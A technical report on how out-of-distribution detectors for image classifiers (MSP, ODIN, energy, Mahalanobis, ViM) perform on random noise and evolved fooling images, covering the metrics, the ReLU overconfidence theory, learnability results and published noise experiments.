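# Random noise and evolved fooling images as tests for out-of-distribution detectors

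## Out-of-distribution detectors and the three kinds of test image

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, such as airplane, bird and truck, and ImageNet-1K, the larger collection used in most current work, has a thousand. An out-of-distribution detector is added to a classifier to flag pictures that fit none of the labels, so that a person can look at them or the system can decline to answer. Researchers test these detectors mostly on photographs of unfamiliar things, but also on artificial pictures. These include random static, either Gaussian or uniform, and "fooling images", abstract patterns that a search procedure has altered until a classifier assigns them to some class with near certainty.

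### Why a classifier has an answer for everything

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. Write zₖ for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit to 6 increases its class's probability to 99%. The probabilities add up to one for any input, and there is no "none of these" class, so a picture of static gets a label just as a picture of a truck does. The least confident output gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K, which requires all the logits to be equal.

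In practice, a classifier's output probabilities for random noise can be far from even. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

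Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Several of the detectors below try to recover that level.

### From a score to a detector

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data. This report follows *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) in counting an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it contains no object from any of the classifier's classes, not even in the background.

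A detector consists of a score S(x), computed for each image x, and a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector accepts the image as ID; otherwise it flags the image as OOD. In this report, a higher score always means more ID. Some software uses the opposite convention. For example, PyTorch-OOD, a Python library of detectors and test sets, gives outliers the higher score, according to the *pytorch-ood* page on PyPI.

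Seven scores matter here.

| Score | Formula | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (MSP) | maxₖ pₖ(x) | Unfamiliar inputs should spread the probability more evenly |
| ODIN | maxₖ pₖ(x̃; T), where x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x; T)) | Soften the softmax, nudge the image towards its predicted class, then read the confidence |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ zₖ(x) | Skip the softmax and keep the raw strength of the top class |
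| Energy | log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x)) | Pool the evidence for all classes |
| Mahalanobis distance | −minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ) | ID images should land near the centre of some class |
| ViM | log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x)) − α‖r‖ | Take the energy score and subtract a penalty for unusual features |
| Cosine similarity | maxₖ h·μₖ / (‖h‖ ‖μₖ‖) | Compare the direction of the features with each class, ignoring their length |

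Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. They claimed that confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, and a detector needs only this ranking. They did not claim that MSP is trustworthy as a probability, and the 91% on noise shows that it isn't.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN to widen the gap in confidence between ID and OOD images. ODIN divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax; the paper tested values from 1 to 1,000. At high T all the probabilities are close to 1/K, but the largest one still ranks the images, to a first approximation by how far the largest logit is above the average logit. ODIN also uses the gradient ∇ₓ to move every pixel value a small step ε in the direction that raises the confidence.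 Liang and colleagues found that this step can raise the confidence more for ID images than for OOD images. They tuned T and ε on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set.

If temperature scaling helps mainly by bringing the score closer to the logits, a detector might as well use the logits directly. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) traces the maximum-logit score to this observation.

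The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Energy proper is low for familiar inputs, so the score in the table is the energy with its sign reversed. It has an exact relation to the two scores before it:

log(MSP) = maximum logit − energy score

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image from its own test set and 0.99 to one from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. No sensible confidence threshold separates the two, but their energy scores were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD image sets, the detector wrongly accepted an average of 51% of OOD images with MSP and 33% with energy. By the same identity, the energy score and the maximum logit differ by only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99, so energy adds little to the maximum logit on images that a classifier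 places in a class with near certainty.

Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID images, and that the score therefore tracks how common an input is in the training data. This argument seems weaker than the experiments, because the training loss depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy but not the loss, so the loss itself doesn't determine the absolute level of the energy score. Another problem is that some classes get high logits almost regardless of the image. *TriScore* (2026), a detector that still uses energy as one component, subtracts each class's average logit first.

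The last three scores in the table are computed from the features h, the list of numbers in the layer just before the logits. Bitterwolf and colleagues call such detectors feature-based. Mahalanobis distance uses the mean feature vector μₖ of each class over the training images and a shared covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest mean, where deviations count for more in directions in which ID images hardly vary.

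ViM, or virtual-logit matching, uses the fact that training features lie mostly in a limited set of directions. The residual r is the part of h outside those directions, and the constant α scales its length to match the logits. An image with a strong top logit can still get a low ViM score if its residual is large. Cosine similarity needs only the class means, and it ignores feature length, so large features do not raise an image's score.

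### Two measures, worked through

A good score is higher for ID images than for OOD images, and the two most common measures of this are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

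A detector might give ten ID images scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.60, and five OOD images scores of 0.96, 0.75, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. Accepting nine of the ten ID images would reach only 90%, short of the required 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept all ten. That threshold also accepts two of the five OOD images, those scoring 0.96 and 0.75, so FPR95 is 40%.

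To calculate AUROC, we compare every ID image with every OOD image, which makes 50 pairs. Three ID images score higher than the OOD image at 0.96, eight score higher than the one at 0.75, and all ten score higher than each of the other three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 41 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 82%.

A detector can have a very poor FPR95 and a respectable AUROC on the same test set, because FPR95 is very sensitive to the few ID images on which the classifier is least sure. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, the threshold would drop with it, four of the five OOD images would pass, and FPR95 would double to 80%, while AUROC would fall only to 78%. AUROC can also fall below 50%. If all five OOD images had scored 0.999, it would be zero, because every OOD image would rank above every ID image.

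Some papers instead report the true negative rate, the share of OOD images that the detector correctly flags. It equals 100% minus FPR95, so it is 60% in the original example. Higher is better for this rate, so mistaking it for FPR95 can make a poor result look good.

FPR@95 also depends, less obviously, on which class a paper calls "positive". The definition above treats ID images as the positives, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of detectors, uses OOD images. Read literally, its FPR@95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, that means catching all five OOD images, which takes a threshold just above 0.96 and wrongly flags seven of the ten ID images. The same fifteen scores then give an FPR@95 of 70% rather than 40%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

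### The three test sets

In a Gaussian noise image, the red, green and blue values of every pixel are independent random draws from a bell curve. Draws outside the allowed range of pixel values are clipped to the nearest limit, so a sizeable share of the values sit exactly at the minimum or maximum. That share depends on the width of the curve, which varies between papers. The image looks like harsh coloured static.

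Uniform noise is generated the same way, but from a flat distribution, so every value between the minimum and maximum is equally likely and values don't pile up at either end. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person, but they are different inputs to a network, with different contrast, and a detector's result on one does not show how it will do on the other.

The commonly used set of fooling images comes from the 2015 paper *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that maps a pixel's coordinates to a colour, generates each image. CPPNs tend to draw stripes, gradients and repeated shapes, so the images look nothing like static. An evolutionary algorithm varies these networks at random and keeps the variants whose images a classifier assigns to some class with higher confidence.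 The set contains 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten runs.

Pure noise is different from a photograph with noise added, and *PyTorch-OOD* (Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier, 2022) classes the first as "synthetic" data and the second as "corrupted" data. A detector should flag pure noise because it contains no object. A grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution (ID) and want the detector to accept it.

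Fooling images differ from the usual adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a photograph changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier's label changes. Its content is still ID, and the fault is a wrong label. A fooling image doesn't start from a photograph and appears to contain no object, so no label would be right. The techniques are still related. ODIN's nudge is an adversarial perturbation with the direction reversed, since it strengthens the predicted class instead of weakening the true one.

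### Sampled images and searched images

Random noise images are sampled without using a classifier, so a researcher can test many models on the same set. Evolved fooling images come from a search that queries a particular classifier at every step, keeps images that the classifier labels with high confidence, and produces new ones from them.

If a detector flags all of 10,000 random noise images, we can be 95% confident that it accepts less than about 0.03% of such noise. Fooling images don't support a comparable inference because they are not a random sample of anything a camera or a user might produce, so the acceptance rate on a set of them describes only that set. A search can also find inputs too rare for any feasible amount of random sampling to turn up, which is why a model can give no confident predictions on random noise and still have fooling images.

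Testing softmax confidence on images selected for high softmax confidence is also somewhat circular. If new images are evolved against the classifier under test, MSP is almost certain to fail. The ready-made images were evolved against an older network, so the outcome is uncertain, and the test measures how well they transfer to a new one. A detector that uses a different score, such as distance to the class means, has a fairer chance in both cases. But a search can target any score, so a detector that flags images evolved for softmax confidence might still accept images evolved against its own score.

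Selection by a model matters even when the images are not synthetic. ImageNet-O is a set of ordinary photographs. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, its makers picked images on which a ResNet-50, a common classifier, had high confidence. In the example results on PyPI, MSP with a ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 97.6% on SVHN but 28.6% on ImageNet-O, well below the 50% expected from chance. Part of the shortfall comes from ID objects, which Bitterwolf and colleagues found in about 20% of the ImageNet-O images they checked. But if those images ranked exactly like ID images, with an AUROC of 50%, the AUROC on the rest would still be about 23%. Photographs selected for high confidence can therefore defeat a confidence detector about as thoroughly as one might fear images evolved for high confidence would.

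### Why test on images that no user would send

Random noise and evolved fooling images are used as tests partly because they are easy to obtain. A few lines of code can generate any amount of noise, at any image size, with no labelling. The fooling images took considerable computation to evolve, but the finished set is free to download.

Noise also certainly contains no ID object, whereas a photograph may. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the popular OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. Objects from the thousand ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. A detector that rightly accepts a hayfield, because "hay" is an ImageNet class, is then marked wrong. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were of this kind. To build their own replacement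 set, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image by eye and kept 5,879, a slow process that noise doesn't require. The absence of ID objects is more of an assumption for fooling images, because a pattern evolved towards a class may pick up some of that class's appearance.

The third reason is that real equipment sometimes delivers images without content. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that any evaluation should include simple synthetic images because cameras malfunction or get covered. Their clearest examples are plain black, white and grey frames. The argument is weaker for random noise, because a failing sensor can produce static but is unlikely to produce static in which every pixel is independent of its neighbours. It doesn't apply to fooling images, which no fault produces. Those are worth testing because someone might make them on purpose, or because of what they reveal about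 the classifier.

PyPI's page for version 0.3.0 of PyTorch-OOD lists all three sets (fooling images, Gaussian noise and uniform noise) in one table of datasets, alongside implementations of MSP, ODIN, maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis distance and ViM. In PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.noise*, both noise sets are generators that take a size and a random seed and sample images on demand, without using a classifier. The set in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fooling* is a fixed archive to download, because recreating the images would require the search that produced them and the network it queried. Kirchheim and colleagues used the 10,000 fooling images as one of four OOD sets for their ImageNet models.

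The library is actively maintained. pepy.tech's *pytorch-ood* page dates version 0.4.0 to October 5, 2026, and lists 959 downloads in the preceding thirty days. That figure includes automated traffic and covers the whole library, so it doesn't show how many people use the noise or fooling sets. The standard benchmarks in OpenOOD v1.5 include neither. For ImageNet-1K they consist entirely of natural images, so anyone who wants to test a detector on random noise has to add that test separately.

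## What theory predicts about confidence far from the training data

Classifiers built from ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, eventually become more confident as their inputs get less like the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that softmax confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. The theorem doesn't directly cover noise images, because pixel values have a maximum, but the reasoning behind it helps explain which detectors can fail and on what kind of input.

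### The ReLU theorem

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit in a network switches between these two states, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits follow a single linear formula:

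z(x) = Vx + a

Here V is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and a is a list of constants; both differ from region to region. The description covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and max and average pooling.

The theorem has one condition, which is that no region's matrix V contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0 there is a factor λ > 0 and a class k such that

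pₖ(λx) ≥ 1 − ε

and pₖ(λx) tends to 1 as λ grows.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. Every region is convex, so the ray can't re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as λ increases. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Two classes can tie for the highest rate, but because their rows in V differ, this happens only for a set of inputs with zero volume.

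Suppose a network with two classes has logits 2x and x for a single positive input x. The first logit is larger by x, so the network's confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This confidence is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10. Adding a positive constant to the second logit only delays the rise. With logits 2x and x + 3, the network predicts the second class with 88% confidence at x = 1, the two classes tie at x = 3, and confidence in the first class reaches 99.3% at x = 8.

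Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates the condition, unless its output is constant. One could try to get low confidence far from the data by forcing identical rows in the outermost regions, but they consider it completely open how to do this in training. Softening the softmax, as ODIN does, doesn't help either. If the logits are divided by a temperature of 1,000, the confidence still reaches 99.3%, but at x = 5,000 instead of x = 5.

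The softmax alone does not cause the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved nearly the reverse for radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps, exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), centred on the training points xₗ. Far from every training point all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal. Let A be the largest total difference between the bump weights of any two classes, and r the distance from x to the nearest training point. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

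r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.2, and beyond it no class gets more than 11% confidence.

### Bounded pixels and normalised features

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so the ray through an image soon leaves the valid range, possibly long before it reaches its last region. Within that range, the logits of a continuous network are bounded, so its confidence must stay below some maximum less than 100%, though that maximum might still be 99.99%. The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out high confidence on noise images.

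Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, and repeated this 10,000 times. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST set), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had invalid pixel values, but when they clipped the images back to the valid range, each of the four classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

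The pixel limits alone don't prevent overconfidence, although the clipped images are no longer ordinary noise. At a scaling factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 is clipped to the maximum. That is 88% of the values in uniform noise, so the image is mostly white with coloured specks. The typical CIFAR-10 confidence on the unscaled noise must have been below 99.9%, because otherwise no scaling would have been needed.

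Whether the theorem applies also depends on how a network normalises its features. After training, batch normalisation multiplies and shifts each feature by fixed numbers, so the network stays linear within each region. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, divides an image's features by their own standard deviation, so the network is no longer linear within each region. If layer normalisation comes just before the last layer, it bounds the length of the feature vector, and therefore the size of the logits, however extreme the input.

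That limit gives only weak protection if the logits can still be fairly large. If every logit must lie between −s and s, the confidence can be at most 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻²ˢ). With ten classes, this is 45% for s = 1 but 99.96% for s = 5. A classifier needs a fairly large s to be confident about its own classes, and the formula allows an OOD image to get the same logits. This is only an inference from the softmax formula. A real guarantee would look more like the one for RBF networks, and Hein and colleagues call finding a class of neural networks with such a guarantee a very important open problem.

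### Rubbish inputs and linear models

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already made the argument informally in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They call an input "rubbish" if a person would not put it in any of the classes. They argue that modern networks behave much like linear models because their designers chose units that are easy to train, and that a linear model makes more extreme predictions far from the training data than near it. A rubbish input therefore only needs to be far from the training data to get a confident prediction, and larger input values give more confidence. When they changed an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along one direction in input space, the logits followed conspicuously straight segments and the predictions became very extreme.

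In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow et al. fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to several classifiers of handwritten digits and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%. A maxout network, which is piecewise linear, made errors on 98.35% of the samples, a plain linear classifier on 59.8%, and an RBF network on none. The linear classifier's errors show that the problem doesn't require a deep network.

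This noise was more extreme than any valid image, though. Half the values in a standard Gaussian sample are negative. The typical length of a sample (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is √784 = 28, which equals the maximum length for valid pixels, reached by a completely white digit image. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so their lengths are much smaller. The experiment therefore supports the claim about distant inputs better than any claim about clipped noise.

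RBF networks passed the test but were not a practical alternative. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions and related designs, but every model that resisted adversarial changes had high error on its training data.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a reason to expect different results for random noise and for images found by search. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If we change every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by εmn because the small contributions add up. If we instead add random noise with a mean of zero, the expected change in the output is zero.

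A mid-grey image in CIFAR-10 format has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and each can move up or down by 0.5. Suppose a linear model gives every value a weight of magnitude 0.01. Moving each value in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by 0.5 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 15, which is easily enough for near certainty. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the logit typically changes by only 0.5 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.28. A search can therefore find a confident image well within the pixel limits, while random noise with the same contrast has almost no effect. The ratio between the two changes is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with resolution. Real networks aren't linear over such distances, and their weights vary, so I expect the direction of this effect to carry over better than its size.

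Other researchers have disputed the linear explanation of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs two classes of 100 × 100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly and for which no adversarial examples exist, so linearity isn't enough to cause them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the explanation on real networks by calculating exactly where they switch from one linear region to another. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the network switched regions more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Both objections concern small changes to a real image. They don't affect the theorem, which needs linearity only beyond the last border between regions, but they give good reason not to rely on the linear explanation for images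 within the pixel range.

### Regions much larger than the data

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which presented the evolved fooling images, offers as its leading hypothesis that classifiers give these images high confidence because they are discriminative models. A discriminative model learns the probability of each class given an image. This requires only borders between the classes, and those borders divide up the whole space of images. The region assigned to a class may therefore be much larger than the part that real images of the class occupy. An image deep inside the region, far from any border, can then get high confidence without being near a real example.

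There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, while the MNIST training set contains 60,000 images. A classifier with ten classes gives every possible image a label, so at least one class gets about 10²³⁵ or more of them.

The size of a region explains why a meaningless input gets a label, but a classifier could in principle label all this space with only 11% confidence. High confidence also requires the top logit's lead to grow with distance from the border, as it does in a linear model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cite work by Goodfellow and colleagues to support their hypothesis.

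Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a generative model, which also estimates how probable an image is, might be harder to fool because it could lower its confidence in improbable images. In 2014 such models didn't scale to ImageNet. Hein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite later research in which deep generative models assigned unreliable, sometimes very high, probabilities to out-of-distribution images.

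### When the level of the logits helps

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) can separate an image with logits of 10, 0 and 0 from one with logits of 1, −9 and −9. Both have a confidence of 99.99%, but their energy scores are 10.0 and 1.0. If in-distribution images usually score about 10, an energy detector flags the second image and an MSP detector accepts it.

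Energy can also give different images the same score. Logits of 8.9, 8.9 and 8.9 give an energy score of 10.0, the same as the first image, but a confidence of only 33%, so MSP separates the two images and energy doesn't. Energy therefore helps with OOD images whose logits are low overall but have one clear leader, and it can do worse than MSP on images that raise many logits at once.

The energy score can identify only some of the inputs far from the training data. In the two-class example with logits 2x and x, the input x = 5 gives a confidence of 99.3% and an energy score of 10.0. The input x = −5 gives logits of −10 and −5, so the confidence is again 99.3%, now for the second class, but the energy score is −5.0. The energy score rises without limit as x increases and falls without limit as x decreases. Hein and colleagues infer from their theorem that no technique based on the classifier's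 output can identify such distant inputs. That seems too strong, because energy can identify them in any direction where the top logit falls as the input moves further out.

The theory also does not predict how a search for fooling images will reach high confidence. The search can succeed by raising one logit or by lowering all the others. An energy detector would probably accept an image that raises one logit and flag an image that lowers the others.

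Two images can have different features but exactly the same logits whenever a network has more features than classes, as Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD*. The last layer of such a network multiplies the features by a weight matrix, and some changes to the features have no effect on any logit. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the logits. If an OOD image differs from an ID image only in those directions, the two have the same energy score, MSP and maximum logit, but Mahalanobis distance and ViM can still separate them.

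Even in the remaining directions, a change of length D in the features can change the logits by as little as Dσ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix, roughly the smallest factor by which the matrix scales such a change. If σ is 0.01, a change of length 50 may move the logits by only 0.5.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose a penalty on small σ and an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, their changes lowered the average FPR95 of an existing energy-based method from 39.98% to 35.93%. The gain is modest, so most of that method's errors probably have other causes. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the extra layer can't remove the blind directions in the original features, and any benefit from it must come from its effect on training.

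### When small features look normal

Distance scores can detect the inputs described in the ReLU theorem. As confidence approaches 100%, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The last layer can't produce such a gap from bounded features, so the features must also grow without limit. Their distance from every class mean then grows too, and a Mahalanobis detector eventually flags the input.

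Inputs with unusually small features are more of a problem. Mahalanobis distance is scaled by the usual variation around the class means, so the average squared distance between a training image and its class mean equals the number of features. If there are 512 features and they roughly follow a bell curve, the squared distance has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32, so nearly all in-distribution images fall between about 420 and 610. Hardly any real image is close to its class mean, because each one deviates a little in hundreds of directions and the deviations add up.

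The detector only checks that the distance isn't too large. Suppose an input has features close to zero, and the squared distance from zero to the nearest class mean is 300. The detector then ranks this input as more typical than practically every real image, even though no real image has similar features. If that squared distance were 2,000, the detector would correctly flag the input. Whether it flags such inputs depends on how far the class means are from zero compared with the variation within each class.

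I infer this weakness from the formula and can't point to a published theorem that proves it. Only measurements can show whether noise or fooling images have such small features. If they do, the simpler scores should work better. With features near zero, the logits are close to the last layer's constants. If those constants are also near zero, a ten-class classifier has a confidence of about 10% and an energy score of about log 10 = 2.3, far below the 11.19 of the CIFAR-10 test image in Liu and colleagues' example. Small features don't raise an image's cosine similarity either. A Mahalanobis detector could also flag distances that are too small, but it would need a second threshold.

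### No detector works for every kind of outlier

Each score has its own blind spots, and learning theory does not guarantee that a score without any exists. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when OOD detection is learnable. Detection is learnable in this sense if a training method that gets only ID data comes ever closer to the best available detector as the data increase, at a rate that holds for every combination of ID and OOD sources under consideration.

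If in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data can come from any source, detection isn't learnable for any non-trivial family of detectors, because the two kinds of data may overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for any family that has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family can split in every possible way, and it is generally finite for neural networks of a fixed design. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC.

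A useful detector has to accept some images that were not in its training set, since it would otherwise reject every new ID image. If even one of these accepted images contains no ID object, the detector will have an FPR95 of 100% on an OOD source that produces only that image. A search for fooling images is, in effect, a way to find such a source.

Fang and colleagues also show that, for fully connected networks and sources that don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the result offers little practical reassurance. They also find that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style. Overall, they advise against expecting an algorithm that works in every case.

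Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result. They show that detection isn't learnable in general even when ID and OOD data don't overlap and there is no limit on the number of training samples or the family of detectors. This disproves a conjecture in the earlier work. But detection becomes learnable if ID and OOD data are always more than a known distance τ apart. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training sample. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer and fewer ID inputs as the samples fill the space.

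If the ID data also have a limited extent, as images do, then for any desired accuracy, some fixed number of samples is enough. That number could be enormous for images, since it may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result still helps explain why distance detectors work when they do. Garov and Chaudhuri note that these methods all rely on some geometric separation between ID and OOD data, and an input with small features near a class mean would violate that assumption.

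Uniform noise technically violates even the weaker assumption that in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, because it has a negligible but nonzero chance of producing any digital image, including a photograph of a truck. Yet a few lines of code that check whether neighbouring pixels are similar would flag practically all of it. This is consistent with the theorems because they rule out a guarantee for every possible OOD source, and uniform noise is only one. For the same reason, the theorems give no basis for assuming that a detector that passes on uniform noise will also pass on fooling images, or even on noise with a different contrast.

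## Experiments with random noise

People recognise random static at a glance, yet detectors' published results on it range from perfect to far worse than chance. Most of this variation comes from the network the detector is attached to. Some comes from the noise itself, because researchers call images with very different contrast "Gaussian noise".

### The recipes

Liang and colleagues drew every red, green and blue value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1. That range extends only half a standard deviation to either side of the mean, so about 31% of the values become exactly 0 and another 31% become exactly 1. In nearly a quarter of the pixels, all three values are 0 or 1, which makes the pixel pure black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. The paper doesn't give these figures, but they follow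 from the distribution and the clipping.

The Gaussian generator in PyTorch-OOD uses a scale from 0 to 255, with a mean of 128 and a spread of 128. It also clips, but its curve is half as wide, so only about 32% of the values end up at 0 or 255. The documentation calls the spread a variance, but the code uses it as a standard deviation. Anyone who rebuilt the set from the documentation would use a standard deviation of about 11 and get flat grey images with a faint grain.

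*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the maximum logit as a baseline for large classifiers. Its test sets include Gaussian noise and Rademacher noise, in which each value takes one of two levels with equal probability. If those levels are the pixel limits, every value is saturated.

The figures in this table are calculations from the recipes, on a scale where valid pixels run from 0 to 1.

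| Noise | Values at a limit | Standard deviation of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Rademacher, at the pixel limits | 100% | 0.50 |
| Gaussian, Liang and colleagues | 62% | 0.43 |
| Gaussian, PyTorch-OOD | 32% | 0.36 |
| Uniform | under 1% | 0.29 |
| Gaussian, PyTorch-OOD with 128 as the variance | 0% | 0.04 |

The noise that Goodfellow and colleagues used doesn't fit in the table, because they didn't clip it. It has a standard deviation of 1, and 66% of its values lie outside the valid range for a digit image.

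Resizing changes the noise again. PyTorch-OOD generates 224 × 224 pixel images by default. If a user shrinks them to 32 × 32 by averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, the standard deviation falls by a factor of seven, from 0.36 to 0.05, and the noise turns almost grey.

### Results from 2014 to 2022

The experiments below are old, and most used small networks trained on digits or on 32 × 32 photographs, so their percentages are a poor guide to current classifiers.

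In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks on random noise and counted an error whenever a network gave some class a probability above 50%. Their maxout network for digits made errors on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%. The output layer accounts for part of this. Separate yes-or-no outputs for each class can all be low at once, unlike softmax probabilities, and replacing the digit network's softmax with them lowered its error rate to 68%.

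Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well confidence ranks the images, instead of counting how often it passes 50%. A detector can do well by this measure even when confidence on noise is far above 50%. Their digit classifier's confidence on noise averaged 91%, but when Liang and colleagues ran MSP with the same design of classifier on 10,000 images of each noise type, the AUROC was 99.7% on Gaussian noise and 99.9% on uniform noise, and the FPR95 was 0.0% on both. The two papers may have generated their noise differently, but their results are compatible, because 91% is low for a classifier that is almost certain about nearly every real digit.

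For networks trained on photographs, the result depends heavily on the network. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) tested two other network designs with Gaussian noise generated the same way as in Liang and colleagues' paper. Together the two papers give MSP results for five designs, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with a hundred classes. WRN stands for Wide ResNet, followed by its depth and width.

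| Network | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 0.3% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 84.3% |
| DenseNet | 12.3% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 81.8% |
| WRN-40-4 | 21.8% | 96.5% | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| VGG-16 | 20.6% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-44 | 38.2% | 84.2% | 68.5% | 51.2% |

WRN-28-10 is the most accurate of the five classifiers on both sets of photographs. By FPR95, it is the best at detecting noise when trained on CIFAR-10 and the worst when trained on CIFAR-100.

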